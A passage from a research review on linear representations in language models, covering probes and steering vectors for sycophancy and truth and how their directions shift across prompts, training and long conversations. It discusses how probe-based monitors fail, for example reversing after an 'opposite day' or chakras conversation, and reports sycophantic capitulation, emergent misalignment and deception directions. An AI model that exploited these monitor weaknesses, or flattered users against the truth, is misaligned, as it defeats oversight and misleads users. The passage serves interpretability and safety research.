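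The closest existing evidence concerns the truth component. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Pandey identified the heads whose output differed most between prompts in which the user stated a wrong opinion and prompts in which the user stated a correct one. In 12 models, 40% to 87% of these heads were also among the most important for distinguishing true from false statements. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging isolated facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

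This is good evidence that the signal from these heads helps the model resist false claims. It does not show a conjunction of falsehood and agreement, because Pandey took the activations before the model had replied, when it had not yet agreed to anything. The rise to 81% could also mean that the model agreed more with all claims, including true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter models, silencing the heads did not have the same effect, perhaps because other heads could take over.

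Pandey's result is compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes failed on sycophantic lying, because the two studies compared different things. Pandey's direction separates users' false claims from their true ones, so it should resemble a truth direction. Ying and colleagues compared replies in which the model abandoned its answer with replies in which it kept it.

### Persona vectors

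Other researchers treat sycophancy as one trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen's group introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts the method. One prompt encourages a trait, another suppresses it, and the model answers questions under both. A second language model discards answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

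They define a sycophantic persona as one that agrees with the user "regardless of correctness". The vector may therefore combine agreement with true and false claims, and it also depends on what the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues labelled the answers behind the sycophancy vector and found that some accepted the user's premise and others avoided addressing a problem directly, while few offered emotional validation. In OLMo-3-7B, indirect answers became rarer during training.

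The vectors nevertheless worked for steering. They appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and vectors from early in training could still steer the finished chat model. This suggests that post-training adjusts an existing direction instead of creating a new one.

A persona vector can steer successfully even if the three-way separation holds, because it can combine separate directions. Suppose agreement is the direction (1, 0) and praise is (0, 1). A vector built from replies that contain both is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so adding it increases both behaviours.

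Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction for sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" to make models agree less with users' opinions on philosophical questions. These vectors were nearly at right angles to a vector built from sycophantic answers, yet three critical roles achieved on average 68% of its effect in Gemma-2-27B and 98% in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen, random vectors of the same size also reduced agreement on average, so part of the effect there was probably unrelated to the roles.

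### Giving in after pushback

Several 2026 studies instead examine whether a model gives up its position when a user objects. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions and followed its correct answers with an objection such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A linear probe on the activations of Gemma-3-4B classified dialogues by whether the model switched to a wrong answer, with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15.

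Steering along that probe's direction hardly changed the share of correct answers that the model abandoned, which went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering selected attention heads reduced the share to 34.4%, and in Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. The first probe's high accuracy may partly reflect wording, since the sycophantic replies often begin with phrases such as "You are correct to question me!"

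Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, removed that cue by reading the activation just before the second answer in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In a pilot with 52 dialogues, a difference in means had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to calculate it. On new questions in the full experiment, the best AUROCs were only 0.58 and 0.55. The same procedure detected whether the user had objected at all with an AUROC of 1.000, so it could find a strong direction when there was one.

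These results are compatible if probes can detect from a model's activations that it has given in, but can't detect that it is about to, at least in small models. Larger models may represent the decision earlier. Neither dataset can isolate sycophantic agreement, because the user is wrong to object in every dialogue used for the probes. A probe could score perfectly by detecting any change of answer, and would then also flag a model that rightly corrected itself.

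Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual dialogues, the model had corrected a false claim and then accepted it under pressure. In the others, it had been neutral and then endorsed the user's opinion. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both:

| Model | Facts, tested on facts | Facts, tested on opinions | Opinions, tested on opinions | Opinions, tested on facts |
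|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The steering vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, so Gemma seems to use much the same direction for both, while Llama uses fairly distinct ones. But a probe trained on both kinds reached 0.92 on each in Llama, which means one flat boundary was enough for both.

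### Splitting a concept until it looks linear

When "sycophancy" doesn't fit one direction, a researcher can divide it into smaller behaviours and look for a direction for each. This always works if the divisions are fine enough. Suppose a model stores *n* yes-or-no features linearly, each as 1 or −1, and let *v* be one combination of their values. The inner product of *v* with itself is *n*, and with any other combination it is at most *n* − 2. A cut-off at *n* − 1 therefore separates *v* from every other combination.

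Such a split can make each part of a concept linear without showing that the model represents the concept at all. For example, no weighted sum of what a speaker says and what they believe separates honest answers from dishonest ones, but "says yes and believes yes" has a direction, and so does "says no and believes no". Each could be called a kind of honesty. If any concept can be divided this way after a probe fails, the linear hypothesis makes no prediction about the original concept.

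In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by motive into warmth, seeking approval and avoiding conflict, and used a different persona prompt to induce each one in 948 situations. Linear probes on layer 14 of a Gemma-2 model identified the motive with 100% accuracy, but they may have detected the persona prompt rather than the motive. Probes trained without persona prompts still reached 96.7%, though the situations themselves could contain clues. Removing the directions changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so there is little evidence that the model relies on them.

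A split is more informative when researchers choose it for reasons other than linearity and the experiment could show that it is unnecessary. Baez and colleagues use a standard from cognitive science, double dissociation, under which two processes count as distinct if each can be disrupted without disrupting the other. By this standard, dividing sycophancy into facts and opinions is not justified in Gemma but is partly justified in Llama. In Llama, steering with the matching vector changed the rate of giving in by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions, while steering with the other vector changed it by 11 and 19.

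Anyone can also tell sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise apart without examining the model, by checking whether a claim is true and whether a reply contains praise. The directions follow the same pattern across datasets and models. These are good reasons to accept the three-way division, although the evidence for controlling the two kinds of agreement separately is weaker than the evidence for distinguishing them.

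A single monitor could detect sycophancy even if it has separate parts. Let *f* be 1 if the reply agrees, *g* be 1 if the claim is false, and *p* be 1 if the reply contains praise, with each 0 otherwise. The score *f* + *g* + 2*p* is at least 2 for sycophantic agreement or praise and at most 1 for everything else, so a cut-off at 1.5 detects both. A linear probe trained on all combinations of *f*, *g* and *p* could learn this rule, but its direction would reflect the developer's list of unwanted behaviours rather than one concept in the model. It would also miss behaviours not on the list, such as withholding criticism.

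## Whether the geometry stays fixed across contexts

A developer estimates a direction from one set of examples and then applies it to conversations that may look quite different. This works if the concept keeps the same direction across contexts. But if context changes which features matter, as it does in human similarity judgements, the direction may rotate between settings or come to represent something else.

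### What each view predicts

Suppose that in a given context, true statements have activations around *m* + *d* and false ones around *m* − *d*, where *m* is the average activation for that context. The average scores that a probe with weights *w* gives the two groups then differ by about 2(*w* · *d*). If the direction is fixed, *d* is the same in every context, so a probe fitted once should rank examples well in any of them, and steering should push every answer the same way. The average *m* may still change between contexts, which raises or lowers all the scores in a context together. This leaves the AUROC in that context unchanged but can put the cut-off in the wrong place.

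If the direction depends on context, *d* itself rotates when the context changes. A probe that points along the old direction then measures a gap between the groups that shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. The gap is zero at 90 degrees and reverses at larger angles.

A probe can still work well after the direction turns moderately. By the same rough calculation as for transfer between kinds of harm, a probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.998 would still have about 0.96 if the direction turned until its cosine with the old one was 0.6, and about 0.87 at a cosine of 0.4. A low cosine therefore doesn't mean that the probe has failed, and many studies report only the cosine or only the probe's performance.

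### Why steering is unreliable

Every prompt in a dataset is a slightly different context, so steering many prompts with one vector tests whether the direction is fixed. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) did this for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each question in the datasets has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, a question about impatience offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun appended each answer in turn, recorded the activations at layer 13, and averaged the differences over 250 questions to get a steering vector.

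On 500 new questions per dataset, adding the vector usually raised the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour, but it lowered them in about a third of cases. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun counted any fall, however small, so many of these cases would not have changed the model's answer.

Two geometric measures correlated significantly with larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. One was the average cosine between the steering vector and each question's activation difference. The other was the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

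Braun also compared the length of the individual differences with the length of their average. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the individual differences are about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is one divided by this ratio. That gives roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets, where the difference for a typical question points about 60 degrees away from the vector, and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

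Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation for many behaviours, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. But the low cosines may have another cause. The activations come from the answer token, so each difference also includes the difference between two answers such as "A" and "B". If the answers are balanced, this part points one way for half of the questions and the opposite way for the rest, so it cancels out in the average. Suppose the behaviour adds the same component of length 1 to every difference, and the letters add a component of length 1.7 at right angles to it. Each difference then has a length of about 2 and a cosine of about 0.5 with the average, even though the behaviour's direction is fixed.

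Earlier research cited by Braun traced part of the unreliability of steering to models' preferences for particular answer tokens. A steering vector that kept some of the component for the answer letter would push the model towards "A" even when "B" was the target.

Logistic regression separated the two groups almost completely, even for a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used for fitting, and there were only 1,000 of them.

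The direction also depended on the prompts used to find it. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Part of this difference arose because some vectors were taken from the answer token and others from the token before it. No kind of prompt clearly worked best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others. Better prompts are therefore unlikely to make these behaviours easier to steer, at least in this older model and with multiple-choice questions.

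### Changes during reasoning

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found that representations can change while a model works on a single problem. They gave QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, such as "attack" for "pick up". They made 15 versions with different words and averaged the activations for each action at intervals during the reasoning.

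At first, the model's representations of the words for the same action in different versions of the puzzles had little in common. They grew more similar as the model reasoned, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. Inserting the later representations at an early stage raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%, so this shift in representations helps the model solve the puzzles.

This is good evidence that a word's representation can move, but it is not evidence against a fixed direction for the concept. Picking up a block had a similar representation in every version, and the activations for "attack" moved towards it. A probe for that action could keep the same direction throughout, though it would miss the concept early on, before the model represented "attack" as picking up a block.

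### Changes after further training

Training can also rotate a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of only 0.45 between the two models. A new probe fitted to the trained model still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the distinction remained linearly readable. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99, so this may be weak evidence of how the model represents reasoning. Nabi also used a publicly released model instead of training one, so the two models may differ in ways unrelated to the reinforcement learning.

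*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied truth in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had it adopt 15 historical personas, including Darwin in 1882, and measured whether the probe's scores for falsehoods the persona would have believed moved towards those of true statements. One such falsehood was that an invisible "aether" carries light. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement 1.

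They compared two ways of training a persona. One fine-tunes the model on 300 questions answered in character. The other, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview and includes training on self-descriptions. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. For the misaligned model, the falsehoods in the table deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them.

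| Training | Cosine with the original truth direction | Rise in the falsehoods' score | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.82 or 0.97 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% |

The two cosines in the first row come from different places in the paper. For the misaligned model, the last column covers a wider range of false claims than the rise in score does.

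Under emergent misalignment, the original probe showed a rise at least as large as the new probe's, so the rise is not an artefact of fitting a new probe. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly changed, so the training did not simply raise every score. After Open Character Training, the original probe also detected the rise in scores for falsehoods that the persona believed, but it did not confirm the fall that the new probe found in scores for modern truths that the persona would have rejected. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, so a developer who kept the old probe could have missed a change that also appeared in the model's behaviour.

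### Reversals within a conversation

The largest changes occur without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe to Gemma-3-27B's activations on the answers "Yes" and "No" to simple questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. After these three exchanges, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3-14B.

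These probes might have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, the confusion Jayabahu demonstrated with allies and rivals. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data and fitted a new factuality probe. They tested it on two scripted conversations, one where the model discusses its own consciousness and one where it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

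The new probe continued to separate true from false answers to general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of each conversation. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on which answers the researchers counted as true, such as the answer that the model has no subjective experiences. The chakras result is less open to that objection. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

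The effect of steering could also reverse. With no prior conversation, one vector made the model answer "Yes" more often, but after the chakras conversation it made the model answer "No" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the vector still worked roughly as expected.

Documents in the prompt may have a milder effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between "truth vectors" with and without a relevant document in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and more similar in the middle layers. The angle was larger when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training.

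This is weak evidence about truth itself. Adarsh and colleagues instructed the model to support or refute each statement, then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. The resulting vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and "refute" minus "support" for a false one. This sign change affects both the vector with the document and the one without it, so the angle between them doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The angle may measure how the document changes the model's representation of agreeing and disagreeing.

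### Three explanations for a failed probe

A probe can fail in a new context because the concept's representation has moved, because the probe had learned a correlated feature, or because the model is now tracking a different concept. Three tests help to tell these apart:

| Explanation | What the old probe's scores follow | Unchanged probe from training data that separates the concept from likely confounders | New probe fitted in the new context |
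|---|---|---|---|
| The representation moved | Nothing consistent, or the concept in reverse | Fails | Succeeds |
| The probe learned a correlated feature | That feature | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The model tracks a different concept, such as what is true for its character | The different concept | Fails | Succeeds only if the model also keeps the original concept |

Correlated features explain many failures under role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe to separate truth from obedience, and it worked on 15 characters that were not in its training data, so the model's ordinary beliefs had remained readable along a fixed direction. Two further tests showed that earlier probes had learned other features. In one, the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made them more likely than correct ones. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest had an AUROC of only 0.399. In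 the other, the prompt mentioned that a character privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so. The AUROC of a probe trained on plain true and false statements fell to 0.621. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained scored 1.000 on both tests.

Lampinen and colleagues' reversals are harder to explain this way, because they persisted after the researchers separated truth from the expected answer. A general rotation of the factuality direction doesn't fit either, since the probe still worked on general questions. Two other results suggest that the direction follows the role the model is playing. When the model took both sides of a scripted argument about its consciousness, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores hardly changed when the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun.

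The probe may still have detected the answer the model was about to give, rather than whether an answer was true. Opposite-day examples separate the two under one instruction, but they may not cover a model that has spent several turns promoting chakras.

Evidence from role-play prompts suggests instead that the geometry stays largely fixed. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to be a historical figure changed its answers but left its representation of truth nearly intact. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe also kept an AUROC of at least 0.900 on Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues found their reversals. However, Lampinen and colleagues used conversations of several turns, whereas von Klinski and colleagues used a short prompt and a single reply, and the two groups read the activations at different tokens. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the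 chakras conversation would show whether better training data are enough to prevent the reversal.

The hardest explanation to establish is that the model represents the concept along a different direction in the new context. Jayabahu applied a probe that had worked perfectly when the prompt stated the secret value to a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing two numbers. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000. The model may represent stated and inferred values along different directions. But the old probe may instead have detected a copy of the number in the prompt, which would make this another case of a probe detecting a correlated feature.

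### Checks for a fixed probe

A developer who monitors a model with one fixed probe needs labelled examples from each new kind of context, and general questions are not enough. In the chakras conversation, the probe would have passed a check with science questions even though it was reversed on questions about chakras. One solution is to insert questions about the topic, with known answers, at several points throughout copies of the conversation. However, Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

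A small test is enough to catch a reversal. Suppose a developer uses a probe to score a true and a false answer to each of 20 questions, and passes the probe if it ranks at least 15 pairs correctly. A probe at chance would pass about 2% of the time, while one that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would almost always pass. But a probe that ranks 75% correctly would pass about 62% of the time, so the developer needs more examples to estimate accuracy.

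As with the harm and sycophancy probes, the test examples should include some where the concept is present without its likely confounders, and some where the confounders are present without the concept. For truth, these include correct answers that go against the prompt's instructions and false answers that the prompt makes likely.

A change in format can shift every score, so the developer has to check the cut-off even if the ranking holds. Format can also affect the ranking. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted truth probes to plain text and tested them on the same kind of statement in chat format. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but close to chance at layers 24 to 30. Henry (2026) notes in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that a concept's direction can rotate from layer to layer. Comparisons between contexts should therefore use the same layer and an equivalent token.

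Probes need to be tested again after any further training. If the old probe fails, comparing it with one fitted to the updated model helps show whether the concept is still readable. The new probe is not necessarily more reliable, because it can learn a correlated feature instead of the concept, as some of Jayabahu's refitted probes seem to have done.

Some directions may need checking less often. Henry cites a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which representations of 171 emotions generalised across contexts. The main obstacle to checking deception directions is that the checks require labelled examples, and a developer may have none of the next kind of lie a model tells.
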